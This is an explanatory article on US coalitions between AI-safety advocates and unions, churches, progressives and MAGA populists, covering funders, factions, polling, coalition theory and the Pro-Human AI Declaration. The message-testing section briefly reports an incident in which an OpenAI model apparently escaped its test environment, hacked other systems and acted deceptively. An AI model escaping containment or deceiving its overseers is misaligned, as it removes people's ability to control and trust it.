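# Coalitions between AI-safety advocates and political groups of left and right

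## The groups involved and the forms a coalition takes

Coalitions between AI-safety advocates and political groups of left and right press for strong rules on advanced artificial intelligence. Most are in the United States, and most date from 2025 or later. AI-safety advocates are organisations and activists who want such rules chiefly because they fear a catastrophe or a loss of human control over AI. Their partners include labour unions, churches, progressive campaigners, conservative think tanks and supporters of President Donald Trump. These partners work together on AI rules but disagree with one another about most other political issues, and many do not share the advocates' fear of catastrophe.

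### The AI-safety side and its money

The AI-safety movement grew out of two overlapping circles. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces one to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who in the 1990s wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and later called for a halt to its development. The other is effective altruism (EA), a movement that began among Oxford philosophers and uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members first focused on extreme poverty. Many then gave more weight to future people's interests, and by 2019 leading EA figures considered rogue AI the most pressing existential threat of the coming century.

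EA matters to coalitions largely because of its donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other large donors, moved about $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs on the money of the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Many of these figures are estimates and some dollars appear twice, but Coefficient's lead is too large for that to matter. (Coefficient also funds Justen's employer, as he discloses.)

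Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in the AI company Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined its staff in January 2025. Advocates disagree sharply about the company. People close to Yudkowsky tend to consider it hypocritical for building what it warns about, while those close to Coefficient tend to see a cautious developer that can set standards for its rivals.

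The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, has a different patron, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI's *Finances* names him as its largest donor by far and rules out donations from Big Tech and from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

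The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI did little fundraising that year and drew on an endowment that Buterin's gift helped to create. The foundation's money may therefore have originally been his, but the accounts do not trace it back that far.

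The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, does technical research, trains new researchers and advocates for safety standards. It wrote the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* reports over 700 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave CAIS about $9.2 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

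### Six factions

In *The AI factions*, Kate Gage (2026), director of the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people fighting over AI policy into six factions: AI Safety, the Tech Right, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The AI Safety faction wants binding rules for the leading AI companies now, and wants the issue to be bipartisan.

The Tech Right is the coalition's main opponent. The faction's largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its members expect AI to bring abundance. They argue that regulation entrenches big incumbents and helps China, and they want preemption, meaning a single federal law that overrides state AI laws.

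AI Ethics includes researchers and campaigners who object to harms that AI already causes, such as racial bias in facial recognition and in courts' sentencing tools. Their relations with AI-safety advocates have been poor, although the two groups might seem natural allies. When FLI published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, some ethics researchers attacked it. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, they objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected present harms.

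The AI Populists are concerned with who holds power over the technology. In *AI Factions*, the guide's September 2026 edition, Gage describes them as fairly open to AI itself but hostile to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage they associate with it. Many of them campaign for a moratorium on new data centres. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund the faction's election work. One of its committees, Guardrails Alliance, aims to make AI-industry money a political liability, although its largest single donor as of September was an OpenAI employee who gave $200,000.

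MAGA Populists take their name from Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene are among their best-known voices. They worry about lost jobs, children, and what AI will do to family and religious life. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a similar group, the "Skeptics", who come from the religious and populist parts of the right and also fear an economy remade around Big Tech. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, from November 2025, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser whose interests he saw as Big Tech's.

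Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* traces the rift between populists and technology investors to immigration as well as AI. Populists' anger does not mean they have access to power. Humans First presents itself as a voice of Trump's base, but unnamed sources familiar with the administration told Axios for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

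Pragmatists, the last of the six, work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

None of these factions has a leader who can commit all its members to a coalition. Building-trades unions want the construction jobs that data centres bring and resist a moratorium, while screenwriters and actors are fighting over consent and pay for training data. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought them to a common position. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) reports a similar split among organisers on the left, some of whom wanted a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control while others thought the technology beyond redemption. The factions also mean different things by "safety". In Gage's glossary, it refers to extinction for the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination for AI Ethics, and child protection for MAGA Populists. The Tech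 Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Why the movement went looking for mass allies

For about a decade, AI-safety donors focused on persuading elites. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants, and people trained with that money took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the change of strategy that followed.

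Part of the reason is that it had become harder to influence policy through elites. Neither the safety nor the ethics camp holds positions of power in Trump's White House, as Justen notes, and people there frequently attack both. Advocates had also not convinced the public to prioritize existential risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked it lowest among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships.

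The public increasingly disliked AI companies, on both the left and the right. This gave AI-safety advocates an opening, provided they could work with people whose reasons differed from their own. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the movement had already broadened its focus from extinction to include mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies, concerns that unions and populists could recognise.

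### Legal vehicles

American law affects how these groups can spend their money. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt charity. It may do a little lobbying but may not support candidates, and donations to it are tax-deductible. FLI is a 501(c)(3), and so is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), according to its *Help us mitigate AI risks*.

A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy group that may lobby freely and do some election work. It generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly. Charities often set one up to do the lobbying that they cannot. InfluenceWatch lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as CAIS's 501(c)(4) sister organisation.

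A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates, as long as it acts independently of them. It must report its donors, but when a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the 501(c)(4)'s name, not that group's donors. Political spending whose original donors stay hidden is called dark money. According to Gage, Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) on the Tech Right's side, held roughly $50 million in September 2026 and had disclosed no donors.

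### Five forms of coalition

Coalitions differ in how much members must give up to join, and a joint statement requires the least. One organisation usually writes the draft and pays for publicity, and the others decide only whether to sign. FLI's allies used this form for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which labour unions and a conservative think tank endorsed alongside Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Opponents of a particular rule can also use it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, signed a letter against age-verification mandates with the conservative group Americans for Prosperity.

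Joint lobbying requires more of the groups, which have to keep to a common demand while a bill changes. Each group normally pays its own staff and can leave when the text no longer suits it. *The Critics are Right*, by Bracy, describes a Californian coalition in which her organisation, TechEquity, leads more than 40 labour, civil-rights, consumer and privacy groups, all left-leaning. The best-known cross-ideological case was looser. In 2025 the senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as did Bannon and Greene, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Commentators call this a "horseshoe coalition", because the two ends of a horseshoe approach each other, but opponents on the left and right can produce such a vote without any common staff or plan.

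When a funder makes a grant to an existing group, the funder decides whom to support and whether to renew, and the recipient's board decides the rest within the terms of the grant. Good Ventures gave CAIS its 2023 money for "general support", which leaves the recipient free to choose its activities, whereas a grant for a named project ties the money to that project. Buterin's gift to FLI left the recipient even freer, because it was unconditional and he has no role in FLI's decisions. In March 2026 he said that he was no longer closely aligned with FLI because it had moved towards cultural and political advocacy, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, an item on a cryptocurrency exchange's news feed. A small group that needs next year's grant is much less able to move away from its funder's views.

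An incubated group starts inside another organisation and later becomes independent. At first the parent supplies the staff and money and makes the main decisions. After the separation a new board should make them, though the parent may keep funding the group. Coefficient Giving began as GiveWell Labs, inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. Incubation appeals to coalition builders because a new group can speak to an audience that no existing partner reaches. It is hard for outsiders to tell when control really changed hands, because related organisations may share costs for years. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed the Future of Life Institute $959,308 for payroll and other expenses the institute had paid on its behalf.

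Paired election committees are the form of coalition that ties money and strategy together most closely. A single network raises funds and spends them through one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Donors provide the money, the network's leaders choose the races, and the candidates have no say. Public First, led by the former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, backs Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. The Tech Right's network, Leading the Future, is set up the same way, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. This form is the least like an alliance of independent groups, because both committees have the same leadership.

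### Coalition, front group and astroturf

Critics often call these arrangements front groups or astroturf, but members of a coalition make their own decisions and can leave. A front group appears independent while an undisclosed sponsor controls it. The definition requires both control and concealment. A union that accepts a grant from an AI-safety funder, keeps its elected leaders and could refuse the next grant is not a front group, even if it says little about the money. An affiliate that operates openly under its parent's name is not one either, however tightly the parent controls it.

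An astroturf campaign is one that a sponsor organises and passes off as spontaneous public action, even if the people who take part sincerely believe its message. ControlAI, a British AI-safety non-profit, paid for an episode of Hank Green's YouTube science programme, SciShow, and speaks openly about the payment. If ControlAI and Green had hidden it, the episode would have come closer to astroturf.

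Dark money is a separate issue because it concerns only whether the public can identify a group's donors. A group with thousands of active members and an elected board may keep its donors secret, while a front group may publicly disclose all of its donors under names its audience doesn't recognize.

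## Choosing allies and finding demands they share

An ally can bring AI-safety advocates voters whom legislators worry about, or an audience the advocates cannot reach alone. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while two videos that ControlAI paid other creators to make drew 1.6 million and 1.8 million. But allies have their own priorities, and the further these are from the advocates', the fewer demands the two sides are likely to share.

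### Support for rules in both parties

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, whichever party they support. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Among those who wanted more were 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents.

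Another poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%, with a margin of error of four points. Republicans chose safety almost as often (73%) as Democrats (80%) and independents (77%). But the question doesn't define "safety", so a parent worried about chatbots and someone who fears extinction would give the same answer.

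The agreement weakens when a rule might let other countries get ahead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead over China. A coalition can therefore expect Republican voters to accept safety tests more readily than a pause that binds only American companies.

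It is less clear how much people care. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A year later, the British research firm Public First (unrelated to the American election network) polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't establish whether concern rose. But AI may now be affecting votes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

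### Which concerns move people to act

Seismic's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. It also cites several polls that put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. The claim that the public ranks existential risk below jobs and relationships is based mainly on a separate test of messages, not on these percentages, which are nearly equal.

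For that test, in October 2025, the researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forced choice stopped people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored best on average. Messages about children scored nearly as well and most consistently, while existential risk came last. Most groups ranked it worst or second-worst, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

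A compelling message may not lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, and they rarely connected their worry to politics.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the group's March 2026 trial. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index that set the top harm, environmental damage, at 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

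The issues rank differently when people are asked what they fear. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A coalition that picks the issue the public fears most may therefore pick one that few people will campaign on.

How poorly the extinction argument performs may also depend on timing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that Engagious, an opinion-research firm, ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of leading AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the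 firm replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk, which had seemed like conjecture in July, now seemed plausible to them.

The order that worked in August began with present harms such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved to the incident, then to future catastrophe, and ended with specific rules. Engagious gives no sample size and names no client, so its findings are more useful for drafting messages than for measuring opinion. Still, they suggest that Seismic's October 2025 ranking may be out of date.

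To work out whom to approach, Seismic also sorted its respondents into twenty clusters by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and the world, then singled out five that combined worry about AI with willingness to take civic action. The clusters cut across the usual categories, and one of them, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", does not sound like a natural audience for warnings about AI. But a cluster has no office or leader to negotiate with, which is one reason coalition builders go to unions and churches instead.

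### Andrew Ng's objection to message testing

Some critics think this kind of research is itself the problem. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers from early 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He criticises advocates who take a one-sided view of a complex issue to benefit their own organisation. He compares them to the oil companies that, he argues, prolonged deadly air pollution by spreading fear of nuclear power.

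Ng does not name the study that prompted the letter. He describes a large test by a British group in which messages about extinction failed while those about warfare and the environment resonated, which fits Social Change Lab's trial. He also says that job loss and harm to children move people to act, which fits Seismic's test better. He credits the AI Panic blog, whose author, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had made a similar complaint before. According to Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, she objected to safety groups tailoring their words to demographic groups after finding that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

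Social Change Lab's own funding appeal supports part of Ng's description. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on the fundraising site Manifund, the group promised evidence that AI-safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". But the appeal was public, and it started from polls in which majorities already worried about AI and wanted more regulation. Its stated aim was to turn that worry into participation. The founder who described the trial in effect answers Ng by advising campaigners to begin with harms that people recognise, leave experts to write the rules, and avoid whipping up outrage.

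Ng suggests asking whether a group's position is consistent or whether it promotes any concern that sways people. That seems a fair standard, and of two groups using the same research, one could meet it and the other fail. A group that has long believed chatbots harm children meets it, even if it leads with that concern because it tested well. A group fails if it takes up data centres' water use only because environmental harm scored 100.

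### Two theories of unlike allies

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, published "Bootleggers and Baptists" in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983. His example was laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want to keep the laws because they profit when their legal competitors must close. The two groups don't need to meet to support the same law. Yandle added that labour, as well as industry, wants regulators to protect it from competition and technological change.

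The theory predicts that an AI rule will last if some supporters believe in it and others profit from it, and that those who profit will try to shape the details. Marc Andreessen drew the comparison in a 2023 essay, with AI-safety advocates as the Baptists and AI companies that want protection from new competitors as the bootleggers. Ng makes a version of the charge in his letter, writing that large AI companies call AI dangerous to block free open-source rivals. Anthropic, which funds Public First Action, could gain from testing requirements that a small company cannot afford. A union that seeks limits on automation also has an economic interest. These interests don't make a rule bad, and an interested party may also be sincere, but they are a reason for a coalition builder to check who gains from each clause.

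In Yandle's account, allies need not share beliefs. The political scientist Paul Sabatier put beliefs at the centre of his "advocacy coalition framework", published in the journal *Policy Sciences* in 1988. He divided them into three layers. The deep core is basic convictions about human nature and justice. The policy core is the main positions on one area of policy, such as how far government should restrain markets there. Secondary aspects are views on the practical details of rules and budgets. People who share a policy core and coordinate over time form an advocacy coalition. Sabatier expected allies and opponents to stay fairly stable for a decade or so, and coalitions to give up secondary points before core ones.

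A teachers' union and a Trump supporter differ in their deep core beliefs and in much of their view of government, but they may both believe that companies should not decide alone how far AI goes. If both hold that belief firmly, Sabatier's framework implies that their alliance can survive losing a clause and continue to the next bill. An alliance based only on dislike of the same bill is what he would call a coalition of convenience, and it will probably end with the vote.

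The alliances over AI are too recent to test a theory that spans decades. Safety and ethics campaigners, who quarrelled over the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, have moved somewhat closer. In February 2026 PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Three years is a short time for core beliefs to change, so the quarrel may not have been about them.

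### Finding the overlap: a worked example

Suppose an extinction-risk group wants to work with a teachers' union, an evangelical association and a MAGA activist. The union cares about its members' jobs and AI's effect on pupils. The association wants to protect children, families and a religious idea of human dignity. The activist distrusts Big Tech and federal agencies, fears for American jobs and wants to beat China. The extinction-risk group wants outside control over the most powerful AI systems and, if possible, a halt to the race to build them.

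The table gives each partner a plausible position on seven demands. A real union or church may well hold different positions, so a coalition builder would have to ask each one. A demand stays on the list if at least one partner wants it and no partner opposes it or is divided over it.

| Demand | Teachers' union | Evangelical association | MAGA activist | Extinction-risk group | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
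| Limits on companion chatbots for minors | Wants | Wants | Wants | Accepts | Yes |
| States stay free to pass AI laws | Wants | Wants | Wants | Wants | Yes |
| Safety tests, incident reports and a shutdown switch for powerful AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Wants | Yes |
| A local say over new data centres | Accepts | Accepts | Wants | Accepts | Yes |
| Stronger export controls on AI chips | Accepts | Accepts | Wants | Wants | Yes |
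| Union bargaining rights over AI at work | Wants | Accepts | Opposes | Accepts | No |
| A halt to the development of superhuman AI | Splits | Accepts | Splits | Wants | No |

The shared demands leave out what the union and the extinction-risk group each care about most. Each can still pursue its own demand separately, as long as its partners do not treat that as a breach. The wording of a demand also affects whether all the partners can support it. They can agree on a local say over data centres, but a national moratorium would set the teachers against the building-trades unions. The activist might drop his objection to a halt if a treaty bound China as well. In Engagious's groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

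Some evidence suggests that voters would accept the surviving list. Engagious found support among both conservatives and liberals for six policies: government tests for risk, incident reports, a "kill switch", chip export controls, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more power for citizens over data centres. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, also reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Engagious's participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the extinction-risk group does not have to persuade its partners to share that worry before working with them. But it would be wrong to treat the participants' support as a mandate for a halt.

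### Whether to build a popular movement

AI-safety advocates disagree about whether to seek mass support. The policy commentator Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would do more harm than good. He published it two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025.

Part of Leicht's case is that useful rules for AI keep changing with the technology. For example, a limit set by the computing power used in training can become outdated within a few years. Experts can change their demands quickly, but a mass movement tends to treat a change as betrayal. Its members also can't see whether they are winning, because they can't observe a fall in the risk of extinction the way road-safety campaigners can count deaths. He therefore expected such a movement to drift towards more tangible causes, such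 as the environment or hostility to corporations.

The rest of his case is about credibility. He attributes the Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state laws to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. If AI-safety donors had already been building groups on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the calls to Congress as manufactured. Officials might then discount even the public support that would have existed without the donors. He also feared that the movement's worst moments would damage the credibility of the experts who advise legislators.

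Events since then have partly borne him out. At the London march, which drew about 300 people, Transformer found that the environment was among the most common concerns, although PauseAI's leaders still spoke about extinction. In April 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and he had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but this was the kind of association Leicht had feared. Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Public support for regulation nevertheless rose between December 2025 and October 2026. That counts against the idea that campaigning would put voters off, but Leicht worried mainly about whether officials would believe the support was real, which polls don't measure.

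Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, makes the opposite case. It starts from a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew, at most, a couple of hundred people. It argues that politicians respond to organised constituents, so advocates should address the concerns people already have about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that whoever turns up will shape the result. He calls the everyday harms symptoms of the power of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody, and he thinks extinction-risk advocates are fighting the same thing from another angle.

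Opposition to data centres supports the claim that concrete harms mobilise people. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. It is much less certain that people who join a campaign over a data centre will go on to support rules on superhuman AI. Engagious's focus groups are the best evidence that they might, since participants who first heard about present harms became more open to warnings of catastrophe. But those participants heard a script written for that purpose, and nobody has shown that a neighbourhood campaign has the same effect.

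McCoy's argument about corporate power suits populists on the left and the right, but it is awkward for any coalition that takes Anthropic's money, and it may put off Republicans who want safety tests but generally trust business. One reader of the Transformer article replied that the movement had to address the populist right in the right's own language, or AI risk would look like another left-wing cause.

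The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that paired its work on AI with legislation against child sexual abuse material. A labour group or an artists' group could do something similar. Such groups would also address everyday concerns, but without forming a single movement under the AI safety label. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht complained that the safety movement had committed too much to one political bet because it lacked genuine breadth. The post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* rejects this caution altogether and calls for confrontation to force politicians to consider a pause.

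### Whether partisan allies spoil the issue

Many advocates fear that America's political parties will harden their positions on AI against each other, as they did on climate change. *The current AI strategic landscape* expects "a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a left-versus-right issue. Its author wants right-wing allies but refuses to pretend to be conservative.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post from 30 November, Garrison (2026) thinks this fear is misplaced for an issue as popular as AI regulation. He argues that taking up a popular cause makes a partisan politician look better without making the cause look worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intensely partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars, many right-wingers insulted him but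 agreed with him. Garrison concludes that funders should support groups on both sides, and that few groups will refuse money because the donor also funds their opponents. He says donors who are famous partisans, such as George Soros or Charles Koch, may be an exception.

The post is days old, so it can be tested only against earlier events. The moratorium vote favours Garrison, because opposition from Warren and Sanders did not stop Republican senators from voting the same way. The polls also favour Garrison, because neither party leads consistently on the issue. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead.

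Garrison's examples are weaker support for the harder demands. In them, Trump gave up policies that voters disliked, whereas a pause would require him to accept an economic cost that his own voters may link to losing to China. Garrison expects it to be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do anything Trump thinks will hurt the stock market. Republican opinion may also be less settled than the support for "safety" implies. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and they may follow him once he takes a clear position. Partisan allies therefore look fairly safe on tests and child protection, but riskier on a pause.

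### Alliances that rest on a word

A coalition can avoid a partisan split and still have no real agreement. In a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness", AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "conflationary alliance" for people who support whatever a word names but mean different things by it. The alliance lasts only while nobody asks for a definition, so its members have a reason to keep the word vague. "AI safety" is an obvious candidate for this kind of alliance because the factions already use it in different senses.

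Vagueness does little harm when the allies only want to stop something. Opponents of the moratorium could each vote no for their own reasons, and the London marchers could all shout "slow down". Vague demands cause more trouble when a legislature has to write a rule. A bill on chatbots for teenagers could pass under the label "AI safety" and leave the most powerful systems untouched. Legislators might then consider the matter closed.

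*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* describes another danger, that someone else will take over the political will a broad "stop AI" movement gathers. Its example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways but which the railways may later have used to suppress competition. No AI regulator has been captured in this way yet, partly because the United States has hardly any AI regulation.

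A coalition can protect itself by agreeing on an action instead of a value, such as who must test which systems and what happens if a system fails. A coalition that gets this specific usually loses some members. It may lose fewer on the right than expected, because the conservatives in Engagious's groups were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general.

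## Writing a statement that left and right will both sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement whose only demand was a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. According to an FLI summary accompanying *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the first signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the businessman Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates.

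People can sign a one-line ban without agreeing on anything else, but such a ban gives a teachers' union or a church little to tell its members. FLI's next text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, kept the ban as one of 33 principles. The others cover children, family life, privacy, monopolies and companies' legal liability. The names FLI had advertised in 2025 were individuals, but more than 40 organisations backed the declaration on release, according to NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president.

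### From private invitations to a ratified text

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded FLI, recruited people privately. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that Tegmark spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. She found FLI's views close to the guardrails her union had already written for AI in schools. She helped draft the declaration but could not attend the final meeting. Tegmark also invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who is now at Humans First, first to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to New Orleans.

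The coalition did most of the drafting before the New Orleans meeting. According to FLI's press release, it wrote the text at several in-person workshops and then met to ratify it. NBC News names the teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats among the drafters, and describes FLI as convener and facilitator. Neither account shows who wrote which clause.

About 90 people then met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. Even the least popular position in the declaration won the approval of 94% of them, which would mean about five objectors. That is high, but FLI had chosen the guests, and the workshops had probably already removed the worst disagreements.

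Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed. He gave three examples: AI alone should not control lethal weapons, companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and AI should not have legal personhood. The last two became principles. On weapons, the final text opposes only designing AI that can control weapons of mass destruction.

The meeting almost certainly took place in late January 2026, because both sources from the organisers date it then. The PDF of the text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is headed "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026", and the event's web page, Keep The Future Human's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has the same dates. Nguyen puts the meeting in "early January", and the Institute for Family Studies, one of the signatories, reposted the opening of her article with that date.

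The statement has 33 principles. The PDF lists them in five groups of seven, six, seven, six and seven, and FLI's release and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) give the same total. The event page has 34 entries because "Capability Honesty", a demand that companies describe their systems accurately, appears in both the first group and the last. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also reported 34, and may have worked from a copy with the same duplicate.

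### Why the AI companies were not in the room

FLI had written principles for AI before, with the industry's help. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23, and those who signed or endorsed them included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run rival AI companies. FLI invited nobody from the industry to New Orleans. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, as she had watched corporate interests take over the discussion at other events because of their size and money.

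Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of FLI, gave a more political reason. Former colleagues now headed companies that were racing one another, and the US government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead. On this view, negotiating a text with the companies would have achieved little. Their absence probably also made it easier to include criminal penalties for executives. The drawback is that the people who would have to follow the principles never agreed to them.

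The exclusion applied only to the drafting. FLI let people from the industry sign afterwards, and an early list of endorsers includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta.

### What FLI kept private

The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Participants who spoke to The Verge said Tegmark had invited them, but the list of attendees remained private.

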